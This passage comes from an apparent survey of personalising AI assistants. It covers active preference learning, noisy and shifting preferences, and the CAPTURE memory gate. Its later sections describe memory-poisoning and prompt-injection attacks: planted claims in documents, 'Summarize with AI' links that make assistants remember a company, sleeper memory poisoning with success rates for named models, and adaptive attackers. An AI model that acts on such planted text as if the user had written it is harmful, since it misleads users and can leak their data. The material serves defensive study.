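A system can also learn more from each of a user's answers by choosing which questions to ask. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, assume that existing models can score a response on qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and that users weight these qualities differently. Most people can say which of two responses they prefer, even though few could state their weights as numbers.

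Their method, AMPLe, starts by giving every possible set of weights equal probability. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every set that predicted the user's choice by $1-\gamma$, and that of every other set by $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is an assumed flip rate. This is the same update as in the five-answer example, applied to a range of possible preferences. Because $\gamma$ is above zero, a single wrong answer can't permanently rule out the user's true weights.

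AMPLe then picks the next pair so that, given its current estimate of the user's preferences, the user is about equally likely to choose either answer. Each reply therefore makes roughly half of the possibilities, weighted by probability, less likely. This is like guessing a number by repeatedly asking whether it is above or below the middle, except that a reply doesn't rule any possibilities out.

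Earlier methods used the Bradley–Terry curve for the update, and Oh and colleagues give an example where this produces a badly wrong estimate. A user puts a weight of 0.1 on one quality and 0.9 on another. Nearly all of the questions compare answers that differ only in the first quality, and she always picks the better one, as almost anyone would. Under Bradley–Terry, each of these choices is more likely the more she cares about the first quality, so after enough of them the estimate is that she cares about nothing else. AMPLe's estimate doesn't change after such questions, because every set of weights predicts the same choice. The example depends on assuming $k = 1$ for a user who never makes a mistake, so it really shows that misjudging a user's consistency can distort the estimate itself as well as the system's confidence in it.

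They tested AMPLe on simulated users at several levels of reliability. In a summarisation task, about 23% of answers were wrong at one level and none at another. The table shows how often the estimated weights predicted a different choice from the true ones, in percent:

| Choice of questions | Update | No errors, 20 answers | 23% errors, 10 answers | 23% errors, 20 answers | 23% errors, 100 answers |
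|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to split beliefs | Fixed flip rate (AMPLe) | 0.4 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Random | Fixed flip rate | 4.4 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Chosen to split beliefs | Bradley–Terry | 25.6 | 24.3 | 25.7 | 6.4 |
| Random | Bradley–Terry | 15.7 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 12.4 |

Well-chosen questions beat random ones at every stage with the fixed flip rate. With the Bradley–Terry update, they did worse than random questions over the first 20 answers and were better only by the 100th. Even AMPLe made more mistakes after 100 answers with a 23% error rate than after 20 answers with no errors.

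These simulated users all answered questions about a single text, and AMPLe learned more slowly when the text changed from question to question. Twenty comparisons is also a lot to ask of people who rarely rate answers.

As AMPLe narrows its estimate of a user's weights, the pairs it is still uncertain about are increasingly pairs of options she likes almost equally, and people flip their answers most often on such pairs. The proof that AMPLe's estimate improves with more answers requires $\gamma$ to exceed the user's flip rate on the hardest pair in the pool, so a builder who sets $\gamma$ to the average flip rate will usually set it too low.

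As in the five-answer example, the assumed flip rate $\gamma$ mainly determines how sure the system is, and so when it should stop asking. For a given set of answers, the system favours the weights that agree with the most answers, whatever $\gamma$ is. Oh and colleagues found that AMPLe performed similarly with values of $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.3, at least for users who made no errors.

### Misread statements of priorities

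Users also volunteer their priorities, for example by asking for a "cheap and clean hotel". A language model has to turn such a request into a ranking of those priorities, and it may get it wrong. In *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026) study how much a system can learn when some of these rankings are corrupted. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks from a set of options and learns from the results. Here the system recommends an option, then observes the option's score on each quality and the user's overall satisfaction.

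Even an accurate ranking of a user's priorities may not be enough to tell which option suits them better. In the model that Cao and colleagues use, the chance of each ranking depends only on the differences between how much the user values each quality. A user who values price at 1 and cleanliness at 0 would therefore give the same rankings, equally often, as one who values them at 2 and 1. If hotel A scores 0.6 on price and 0.1 on cleanliness, and hotel B scores 0.5 on both, the first user is better off in A (0.6 against 0.5) and the second in B (1.5 against 1.3). The algorithm therefore learns the differences from users' rankings and the absolute values from their satisfaction with past recommendations.

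In their contamination model, each request is genuine with probability $1-\epsilon$. With probability $\epsilon$, an adversary reassigns the user's values among the qualities before the system gets the ranking, so a user who cares most about price may appear to care most about location. The adversary can choose a different reassignment each time and can base it on earlier requests.

No method can cope with this once about half of the requests are corrupted. Suppose the system has $L$ full rankings of $D$ qualities. The error of any estimator, in the worst case, is at least of the order of

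$$\frac{1}{(1-2\epsilon)\sqrt{DL}} \quad\text{when}\quad \epsilon < \frac{1}{2}-\frac{2}{D\sqrt{L}}$$

Above that threshold, the error doesn't shrink. By this formula, reaching a given accuracy takes about 2.8 times as many requests at 20% corruption as with none, and 25 times as many at 40%. The threshold rises with the number of rankings a person has given, from 25% with four rankings of four qualities to 45% with 100 rankings.

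The defence is to give every request its own correction term and to penalise corrections that aren't zero. The estimator then looks for one set of values that explains most of the requests, and treats a few as misread. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which is the total satisfaction lost compared with always recommending the best option. For $N$ users and $T$ rounds, it grows no faster than

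$$N\left(\sqrt{T\log T} + \sqrt{\epsilon T}\,\log T\right)$$

The average loss per recommendation therefore still falls towards zero. But the guarantee requires uncorrupted satisfaction data, because the algorithm relies more heavily on those data as $\epsilon$ rises. If $\epsilon$ stays fixed, the second term grows as fast as the regret of an earlier algorithm that ignored stated priorities, so the requests improve the guarantee by at most a constant factor.

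In experiments with 20% corruption, the robust version had lower regret than every method it was compared with. In a hotel recommendation task where language models played both the user and the interpreter, regret rose only gradually as ambiguous or corrupted requests were added. Still, the model assumes that each request has the same independent chance of corruption. If the interpreter always takes the programmer's "clean code" to mean code without comments, nearly all of her requests on that point will be corrupted in the same way, and collecting more of them won't help.

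### Are preferences stable enough to learn?

All of these methods assume that a person has a fixed preference behind their noisy answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* considers the objection that this assumption is often false. What people say they want can contradict what they choose, and both can change with mood, context and the wording of the question. A system that adapts to such unstable preferences might amplify noise and behave erratically.

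The paper responds that some preferences are more stable than others. It considers communication style, level of expertise and fields of interest relatively stable, whereas urgency, risk tolerance and desired depth of information legitimately vary with the situation. On this view, a system should learn different preferences over different timescales and track its uncertainty. The paper treats instability as a reason to model preferences better rather than to give up on personalisation.

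The reply cites no data for this division between stable and changing preferences, and other parts of the paper undermine it. Formality is surely part of communication style, yet the paper elsewhere lists it among the preferences that may shift with urgency or emotional state. The paper also notes that novices want different things as they gain expertise. A builder shouldn't assume that communication style is fixed just because it is listed as stable.

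There is some evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Repeated choices in the study of ChatGPT memory suggest a flip rate of about 20%. If that is right, preferences are noisy but can be learned from a modest number of answers. However, that study compared answers written with and without personal memories, so it doesn't show whether preferences about style are more stable than preferences about depth.

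VRF improved on the shared model by only 1.7 points for the real chat users in PRISM, compared with 4.9 points for simulated users whose preferences never changed. Unstable preferences could explain the gap, but so could careless scoring or PRISM's less clear-cut pairs of answers. Whatever the cause, the benefit of learning real people's preferences from a few comparisons is so far small.

*Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports the claim that preferences depend on context. The researchers had a language model rewrite each user's general written profile for one kind of task at a time, keeping 22.8% of its length on average. Across 13 tasks and three models, the rewritten profile scored higher than the full one in 33 of 39 combinations, and the average gain over all 39 was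 3.82 points. Some of this gain came from building the profiles by merging the histories of two different people. With profiles from a single source, the average gains were 1.30 points on one benchmark and 1.69 on the other.

So different tasks call for different parts of a profile. But the experiment tested the removal of irrelevant material, and the researchers excluded pairs of people whose preferences explicitly conflicted. It therefore doesn't show that sorting a person's contradictory answers by context makes them consistent.

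### One preference or two

We can check this for an individual user. If the programmer's four labels for terse answers all came from debugging and the one for detailed answers came from studying, that last label may be the only evidence of what the programmer wants when studying. The earlier calculation treated it as a probable mistake.

A system can compare the two explanations by calculating how likely the five labels are under each. The first explanation is that she has one preference everywhere, and the second is that she has a separate preference in each context, each equally likely to be terse or detailed. With a flip rate of 30%, the labels are 1.6 times as likely under the second explanation, which is far too weak a difference to decide between them. The sensible next step is to get another comparison while she is studying, because a fifth one from debugging would add little.

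Suppose she eventually gives five labels in each context, choosing terse four times out of five when debugging and once out of five when studying. Her overall record is five to five, so a system that ignored context would see no preference at all. How strongly the labels favour two preferences depends on the assumed noise:

| Assumed flip rate | How many times likelier the labels are with two preferences |
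|---|---|
| 10% | 183 |
| 20% | 16.5 |
| 30% | 3.7 |

Underestimating noise is harmful here too, because it makes accidental patterns look like real differences between contexts. The system should also start with a fairly low probability that a user's preferences differ between contexts. If it assumes that one user in five has different preferences in these two settings, the 20% row raises the probability for this user to about 80%, while the 30% row raises it only to about 48%.

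A system has to choose the contexts before looking at the labels, and it is safer to consider only a few that make sense in advance, such as the type of task. If five labels for terse answers and five for detailed ones are divided at random into two groups of five, the groups will be at least as lopsided as four-to-one and one-to-four about 21% of the time. A system that tried ten unrelated ways of dividing them, such as by weekday, device or length of question, would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one such split. Splitting by date carries the same risk, although a system also needs dates to notice preference drift.

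VRF and AMPLe both give each user a single set of weights and leave dependence on context to future work. A builder could run a separate estimate for each context, but that would split an already small number of labels. A reasonable compromise is to start each new context from the user's preferences elsewhere, giving them little enough weight that a few new labels can change the estimate.

Sometimes the labels contradict each other and no sensible context explains why. The programmer may find the two answers about equally good, in which case it makes little difference which one she gets and the system can stop asking. Averaging is also reasonable when the middle option is acceptable, as with a moderately formal tone, but it is a poor choice when that option suits neither setting, as with debugging and studying.

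## Telling a change of mind from a passing remark or a planted claim

Suppose the programmer's profile records that she likes detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, this sentence appears in the assistant's input: "From now on, keep it short and leave out the code." She may have moved into management and mean it. She may want this only for the notes she reads out at the morning meeting. She may be reacting sarcastically to a three-page answer. Or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document the assistant just opened, hoping that she would stop seeing code before it runs.

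The preprint *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory system designed for cases like this, and argues that existing systems decide in advance which statements to accept. Some treat the latest statement as true, so anyone who can get text in front of the assistant can rewrite the profile. Others accept only statements from trusted sources, and so reject some of the user's own changes of mind.

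### The limit on simple rules

Two facts about the sentence are easy to check. One is recency, the time since anything last confirmed the entry that the sentence contradicts. The other is the channel it came through, which could be the user's own message, a tool's output, a retrieved document or a shared file. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how well any rule can work using only these two facts.

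The limit depends on how similar planted claims and genuine changes look. Total variation distance measures this. It is the largest difference between the two kinds of claim in the probability of any outcome, such as arriving in the user's own message within a week. The distance is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance an attacker can achieve by choosing when and how the claim arrives. Whatever a rule accepts, its acceptance rate for genuine changes can then exceed its acceptance rate for this attacker's claims by at most $\delta$. If $F$ is the share of planted claims it accepts and $R$ is the share of genuine changes it rejects,

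$$(1-R) - F \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F + R \ge 1-\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.4$, the two error rates add up to at least 60%. A rule that accepts 20% of planted claims must therefore reject at least 40% of genuine changes in the worst case. Tightening the rule to accept only 5% of planted claims raises that minimum to 55%.

For example, suppose 70% of genuine changes and 30% of planted claims arrive in the user's own messages. Planted claims can arrive this way because users sometimes paste in text they didn't write. A rule that accepts only what is in the user's messages rejects 30% of genuine changes and accepts 30% of planted claims. These error rates add up to 60%, the minimum for a distance of 0.4.

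Hossain and colleagues measured the distance for one simulated attacker on 480 matched pairs of conversations, one with a genuine change and the other with a planted claim. The distance was about 0.34, so the minimum total error was 66.5%. A filter that accepted only claims from the user's channel accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes. The sum of these rates matches the minimum, so no other rule using the channel and the same eight ranges of elapsed time would have had a lower total error on these pairs.

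The bound doesn't apply to rules that use any other information. The conversation history contains more clues, such as whether the user has switched back and forth before. A separate classifier that used the whole history had error rates adding up to only about 33%. But an attacker who sees the conversation can try to imitate these clues too, and Hossain and colleagues don't claim the improvement holds against every attacker.

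### When a question is worth asking

Asking the user avoids the limit because the answer is new evidence. Let $q$ be the probability that the claim is planted, given what the system knows. If the system has to guess, its best guess is wrong with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$. Suppose a question costs $\kappa$, on a scale where a wrong decision costs 1, and the user's answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Asking is then worthwhile when

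$$\kappa + \varepsilon < \min(q,\,1-q)$$

This is the earlier rule for asking about unclear feedback, adjusted for unreliable answers. If planted and genuine claims are equally common and $\delta = 0.4$, a rule that uses only recency and channel is wrong at least 30% of the time in the worst case. Always asking does better than this rule when $\kappa + \varepsilon$ is below 0.3.

In the simulations, delaying an answer by one turn reduced usefulness by 0.094, and 8% of the replies to questions were wrong. Adding these gives 0.174, so the system should ask whenever it estimates the chance of a planted claim at between about 17% and 83%. This range is a rough guide, because Hossain and colleagues haven't established that usefulness and wrong decisions are on the same scale.

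The proof also assumes that replies are equally reliable for genuine and planted claims. A user who clicks "yes" without reading would confirm nearly every claim, genuine or planted. It would help to quote the claim and name its source in the question: "The document you shared asks for short answers without code. Is that what you want, and for everything or just for meetings?"

CAPTURE uses a different rule in practice. It asks the user when the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, passes 1.24. Hossain and colleagues chose this threshold so that the system would ask at most once in twelve interactions. An even split between two actions has an entropy of only 0.69, and one among three has 1.10. A system that gave equal probability to replacing the old preference and blocking the new one would therefore not ask, though this is where a question would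 be most useful. A builder could instead base the decision on how much harm the particular mistake would do.

Ordinary language models often fail to ask the user when they need to. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) gave four models a possible memory and a later situation in which it might be useful. The models had to choose whether to store the memory, use it once, check an outside source or ask the user. The outside source is for facts that may have changed, such as a restaurant's opening hours. Only the user can clarify what she meant.

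Asking a question was the right action in 12 of the 70 test cases. Given only definitions of the four actions, the four models asked in zero to six of these cases. Qwen3.5-9B, which asked in none of them, stored seven as lasting information. With written rules, the models asked correctly in one to nine cases. Three models improved, but Gemma4-E4B fell from five correct questions to three.

A system may rarely need to ask a clarifying question in ordinary conversation. Li, Yao and Zheng also had people label 36 items from real WildChat dialogues. Only two needed a question, while 21 contained information to use once and then forget. The sample is tiny and the later situation was invented, but the result suggests that a system should start by assuming a remark is temporary.

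### Six actions and three timescales

CAPTURE starts by using a small language model to extract any claim about the user's preferences from each new message, document or tool result. The model also records the claim's channel, whether it applies everywhere or in one setting, and whether it sounds permanent. About 70% of events contain no preference at all, so Hossain and colleagues trained the model to extract nothing from them. A second model, the gate, then chooses among six actions:

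| Action | What it would mean for the programmer |
|---|---|
| Retain | Leave the profile alone, because she was joking |
| Add | Store a preference on a subject the profile doesn't yet cover |
| Scope | Keep the detailed explanations, except for meeting notes |
| Revise | Replace "detailed" with "short, no code" |
| Quarantine | Hold the claim without using it, in case she confirms it |
| Ask | Find out from her which of these is right |

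Many memory systems have no equivalent of the scope action, so they have to either overwrite the old preference or ignore the new one. In its own tests, CAPTURE narrowed an entry in 71% of cases where the user's preference depended on context, compared with 4% for StateMem, which replaces an old entry whenever a new claim contradicts it.

Accepted claims go into one of three layers. Stable preferences should last for months, contextual ones belong to a subject or project, and transient ones belong to a single session. CAPTURE's confidence in a claim fades by a factor of $e^{-\gamma t}$ over $t$ days without confirmation:

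| Layer | Daily rate $\gamma$ | Factor after nine days | Days until it halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.01 | 0.91 | 69 |
| Contextual | 0.1 | 0.41 | 7 |
| Transient | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

If the programmer comes back after nine days, a remark from her last session has almost no weight, but CAPTURE still assigns high confidence to her long-standing preferences. Hossain and colleagues chose the rates by testing several values on separate data. When they let the system learn the rates instead, all three moved towards 0.08, and the share of genuine updates the system followed was 3.1 percentage points lower.

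However, elapsed time is an imperfect sign that a preference has changed. After a three-week holiday, the factor for the programmer's contextual preferences would be 0.12, even though a holiday gives her no reason to want different help with statistics.

Fading also doesn't reliably remove a preference that the user has replaced. Confidence makes up only 20% of the score CAPTURE uses to choose which memories to retrieve, while similarity to the question makes up 55%. An outdated preference about answer length is still very similar to a question about answer length. In an experiment described in *TEPA* (2026), a memory that only added entries succeeded 13.8% of the time after users completely reversed their preferences, compared with 83.7% for no memory.

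Over the whole experiment, a memory in which the newest entry replaced the old one succeeded 68.6% of the time. Checking new entries before accepting them raised this to 86.3%. The full TEPA method, which also revokes old preferences, reached 91.0%, though this was no better than having no memory. A builder needs to test separately whether a system accepts the right new claims and whether it withdraws the old ones.

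CAPTURE replaces a stable preference only after the user has confidently stated the change in two separate sessions, or three times in one. The programmer who really has moved into management will therefore get at least one long answer she doesn't want, unless the assistant asks whether her preference has changed.

A quarantined claim can't affect answers, because the part of the system that writes them can't retrieve it. Its weight decays exponentially at a rate of 0.135 per day and reaches 15% after 14 days, when CAPTURE removes it from the active memory. If the user makes a matching statement before then, and the gate classifies it as authentic, the claim moves into the appropriate layer. Of the poisoning attempts that CAPTURE blocked, 58% ended with the claim expiring in quarantine.

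Quarantine makes a wrong rejection easier to reverse, since the system still has the claim. But the user must still repeat the claim within two weeks, so someone who uses the assistant once a month would lose every quarantined claim.

### The trade-off on simulated users

Hossain and colleagues built D-PREFGUARD, a benchmark of 2,400 simulated histories of 12 to 20 turns each. Some contain genuine preference drift, which may be sudden, gradual, recurring or dependent on context. Others contain sarcasm, typos and weak hints, or claims planted by an attacker. The rest simulate users whose preferences never change, or users whose wishes conflict with a safety rule. They kept 480 histories from 96 users for the final test, with text written by a different family of language models from the one used for training.

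The next table gives the main results in percent. A planted claim counts as followed only if an answer acts on it. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the system's answer to one without personalisation.

| Method | Planted claims followed | Genuine updates followed | False updates from sarcasm, typos and weak hints | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 51.6 | 85.7 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
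| StateMem | 34.8 | 81.5 | 24.1 | 66.1 |
| Provenance filter | 20.0 | 74.1 | 19.6 | 61.5 |
| Transformer with the same training labels | 15.9 | 82.1 | 12.4 | 69.3 |
| CAPTURE | 11.5 | 83.5 | 8.9 | 71.5 |

The provenance filter, which accepts updates only from the user's channel, resisted attacks much better than the memory that favours recent statements, but it followed fewer genuine updates. CAPTURE resisted attacks better than the filter and followed more genuine updates, though slightly fewer than the memory that favours recent statements.

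How much these differences matter depends on how common planted claims are. Suppose 1,000 claims contradict users' profiles and ten of them are planted. At the rates in the table, the recency method would miss 142 genuine changes and follow about five planted claims. CAPTURE would miss 163 and follow about one, and the filter would miss 256. CAPTURE is a better choice than the recency method if following one planted claim is worse than missing about five genuine changes. It also has a much lower rate of false updates, which this comparison doesn't count.

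The filter's average combines very different results for different kinds of attack. D-PREFGUARD contains equal numbers of three kinds: instructions hidden in outside content, poisoned summaries, and attacker-written text that the user pasted into the conversation. The filter did slightly better than CAPTURE on hidden instructions (4.8% succeeded, compared with 7.0%) and slightly worse on summaries. On pasted text, 43.6% of attacks got past the filter and 17.5% got past CAPTURE. If a product faced only hidden instructions and pasted text, the filter would be more secure than CAPTURE only if pasted text made up less than about 8% of attacks. A builder therefore needs some estimate of how often users paste in other people's writing.

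Most of CAPTURE's advantage seems to come from its training labels. The Transformer in the table was trained on the same labelled examples and also received the elapsed time as an input, but it stored its memories without timescales. It followed 4.4 percentage points more planted claims than CAPTURE and 1.4 points fewer genuine updates. On 720 events that people had labelled independently, the two systems were about equally accurate at choosing the right action.

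Removing parts of CAPTURE gave similar results. The share of planted claims it followed rose by 22.0 percentage points without the gate and by 14.0 points without the channel information. Removing the timescales lowered the share of genuine updates by 5.4 points. The most elaborate component, a learned differential equation that updates the gate's estimate during silences, improved each measure by only about two points. Developers with limited resources would do well to collect labelled examples of drift, sarcasm and planted text first, and to record the channel of every claim.

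Those labels came from the program that generated the histories, and people agreed with them 83.6% of the time. CAPTURE is also slow, adding about 2.5 seconds per turn, compared with about half a second for the filter.

### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks so far followed a fixed recipe. Hossain and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker with a copy of CAPTURE's trained weights. This attacker generated 32 paraphrases of each planted claim, used the copy to estimate how the gate would react to each, and sent the one most likely to get in. Separately, twelve paid outside testers wrote 240 attacks without seeing the system or the benchmark's templates. The percentages of attacks that succeeded were:

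| Method | Fixed recipe | Adaptive attacker | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMem | 34.8 | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| Provenance filter | 20.0 | 22.1 | 26.3 |
| Transformer | 15.9 | 27.9 | 22.5 |
| CAPTURE | 11.5 | 24.7 | 18.3 |

The adaptive attacker more than doubled the success rate against CAPTURE, to slightly above the filter's 22.1%, though this gap could be due to chance. CAPTURE still follows more genuine updates than the filter, and with only ten planted claims in 1,000, that would usually matter more than a small difference in security.

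The comparison also favours the filter, because the attacker optimised only the wording, which the filter ignores. An attacker who knew about the filter would put the claim in text that the user was likely to paste, a route that already succeeded 43.6% of the time without optimisation. Adapted attacks through pasted text succeeded 38.1% of the time against CAPTURE, so neither defence is strong against this route.

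The 24.7% figure isn't an upper limit for CAPTURE either, because the experiment kept the timing and channel of each attack fixed. Slow attacks, which repeated a small shift over many turns, made up 21% of the fixed-recipe attacks that succeeded against CAPTURE. These look like gradual drift, and Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have a solution.

### Tests on real histories and other benchmarks

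Simulated users change their minds only in ways their designers thought of. As a partial check, 40 people used a plain assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks and labelled the preferences CAPTURE's software had extracted. Hossain and colleagues then replayed each history to every system, with six attacks of their own added. CAPTURE followed 12% of the planted claims and the filter followed 15%, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped widely. CAPTURE's win rate was 67.5% and StateMem's was 63.0%.

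The replay shows that some of the benefit carries over to natural conversations. It is weaker evidence about security, because the attacks came from the same team. When CAPTURE asked a question, the replay supplied the participant's stored label as the answer, so the system never had to handle a careless or ambiguous reply.

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, independently tested six existing memory systems on similar distinctions. Their questions cover true updates, false contradictions that shouldn't replace a stable fact, and preferences that hold only under certain conditions. The twelve users were again simulated, and the false contradictions weren't attacks. No system was best at all three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the systems:

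| System | True updates | False contradictions | Conditional preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 49.7 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 76.7 |
| MemOS | 37.9 | 43.8 | 84.5 |

LangMem handled updates best of the six but was poor at the other two. These results support the view that following changes and resisting false ones are different abilities, though MemOS shows that a system needn't be bad at one to be good at another.

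Tao and colleagues also checked whether the systems recognised that a false statement contradicted an earlier one, and none did so more than about 25% of the time. A system that misses the contradiction can't ask the user about it or quarantine the new statement.

### Changes that users never state

A claim about the user's preferences triggers CAPTURE, but some preferences change without one. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes having her questions answered with philosophical ones, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says that she wants different answers.

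HorizonBench contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. One of the five replies to each question fits what the user wants now and, where a preference has changed, another fits what the user used to want. The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, four of them among the 25, had answered wrongly without the history.

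All 25 models did worse when a preference had changed, but by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. The models therefore favour outdated preferences, but most of their errors have other causes.

In a further test that isolates the problem better, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. People seem to find the inference easier. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, the majority chose the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions. Their task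 was simpler, however, because they chose among named preferences instead of finished replies.

Better retrieval doesn't solve this. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size. A conversation about a new job doesn't look relevant to a question about the style of advice. *STALE* (2026) presents another benchmark for this weakness, testing whether models detect when a new observation invalidates an old memory that it doesn't mention.

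Hossain and colleagues ran CAPTURE on HorizonBench without retraining it, with mixed results. It scored 0.78 on their measure of belief revision accuracy, while the simple recency method scored 0.79. On resolving contradictions, CAPTURE scored 0.72 and StateMem 0.65. HorizonBench contains no attacks, so defending against them brings no benefit there. The provenance filter scored only 0.57 and 0.50 on the two measures.

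The 0.78 isn't comparable with the 52.8% that the best model scores on HorizonBench. Li and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that write CAPTURE's answers, scores 15.9% on a subset of their multiple-choice questions, so Hossain and colleagues must be measuring something different or much easier.

Since a stated change helps so much, an assistant could ask after a major life event whether the user's preferences have changed. Data from Li and colleagues suggest how often this would be worthwhile. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences connected with each event they expected. In 17.5% of the events that took place, between two and five of those ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of one point, the figure was 69.6%, but a one-point shift may be noise in how people answer surveys.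 Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training, so other groups may differ.

If about one event in six changes what a person wants, an assistant that asks after every event will usually be told that nothing has changed. A rough estimate from CAPTURE's simulations is that asking is worthwhile when the chance of guessing wrong is above about 17%, so asking every time would have little or no net benefit. The assistant should ask only when an event is obviously connected to the stored preference. For example, if the programmer mentions that she now manages a team, it can ask whether she still wants the code.

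## Keeping outsiders from writing into a user's profile

Any web page, email or shared file that the programmer's assistant reads can contain a false claim about her, and the assistant may save the claim as though she had made it.

This can happen because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text, with her question, the web page and her stored memories all in the same input. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain that a model can't reliably tell which parts are instructions or where each part came from. They studied agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers, and identified four ways for outside text to reach an agent's long-term memory:

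- The text asks the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The developer has told the agent to save anything useful, and a false claim looks useful.
- The conversation gets too long, so the agent condenses it into notes. A claim that appears in several places looks important and survives, even if all of those places were untrustworthy.
- The agent turns a finished task into a procedure for next time, including a step that an outsider slipped in.

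Only the first of these needs text that looks like a command. An email saying that a colleague has a new address contains no command, but an agent that stores the address may later send confidential messages to a stranger.

### Writing, retrieval and use

Getting a false entry into the profile isn't enough. In some later conversation, the system must also retrieve the entry and the model must act on it. If $w$ is the chance that the system writes the entry, $r$ the chance that it retrieves an entry it has written, and $u$ the chance that the model acts on an entry the system has retrieved, the attack succeeds with probability

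$$P = w \times r \times u$$

An attack that passes each stage 80% of the time therefore succeeds only about half the time. Published success rates often cover just one stage, and some exclude attempts that failed at an earlier stage. Before comparing two rates, a builder needs to know what each is a percentage of.

### Links that plant a recommendation

The best-documented real case is a marketing tactic. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request to summarize the page, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

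Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal operations. The practice probably spread because free software makes it easy to add such buttons to a site.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many later answers changed. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that researchers could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. The one saved entry it shows comes from a demonstration with an invented website, and its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The report is good evidence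 that companies want to do this and can do it easily, but it doesn't establish that anyone received worse advice as a result.

The method also gets around a simple provenance check. The prompt appears in the user's input box, so a system that labels text only as "user's message" or "web page" will attribute it to the user.

### Sleeper memory poisoning

Researchers have to run such an attack to measure how often it succeeds at each stage. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory that has no effect until a later conversation. The attacker controls only the document and can't see the user's memories or take part in the later conversation.

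The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories, making 700 pairs. In 500 of them, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or character, and in the other 200 it concerned actions the assistant should take. An automated search found a reusable wording that made assistants save whatever memory the attacker chose. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers placed false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the document.

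The table gives results in percent for three of the six models tested. The model itself selected what to save, and the later request was about the same subject as the false memory.

| Model | Subject of the false memory | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Preferences and beliefs | 99.8 | 92 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 | Actions | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Preferences and beliefs | 96.2 | 95 | 85 |
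| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Actions | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Preferences and beliefs | 64.2 | 91 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Actions | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the false memory in 99.8% of all attempts. Multiplying across that row gives an overall success rate of about 50%. The study also highlights that models acted on 60–89% of false memories about actions, but that range covers only memories the system had already retrieved.

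Pulipaka and colleagues also combined the stages and found that, across the six models, 41–74% of attacks on preferences and beliefs succeeded from start to finish, as did 3–66% of attacks on actions. When the later request was about something else, these rates fell to at most 1% and 5% respectively. For example, a false memory about the programmer's favourite code library would have little effect when she is planning a holiday.

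Claude's overall action rate was low almost entirely because it rarely wrote the memory. Once the memory was in its input, even Claude, the most cautious model in the test, acted on it 60% of the time. The write stage is therefore the most promising place for a defence.

The write rate also depends on the software around the model. When a separate program decided what to save, the rate for preferences and beliefs fell from 99.8% to 75.0% on GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% on Claude. The attacker's wording matters even more for some models. An older attack not optimised for this purpose succeeded in 4.2% of attempts on GPT-5.5 but in 79.0% on DeepSeek.

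Finally, the researchers tried 25 attacks by hand on each of the public websites for ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. These figures cover only whether the memory was saved, not whether the assistant later used it. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so the results confirm that live products are vulnerable but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

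### GhostWriter and MPBench

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. Their attack, GhostWriter, delivers a false fact or workflow in an ordinary-looking message. They gave each agent the memories of a simulated working week, then ran 16 scenarios against five memory systems with four language models.

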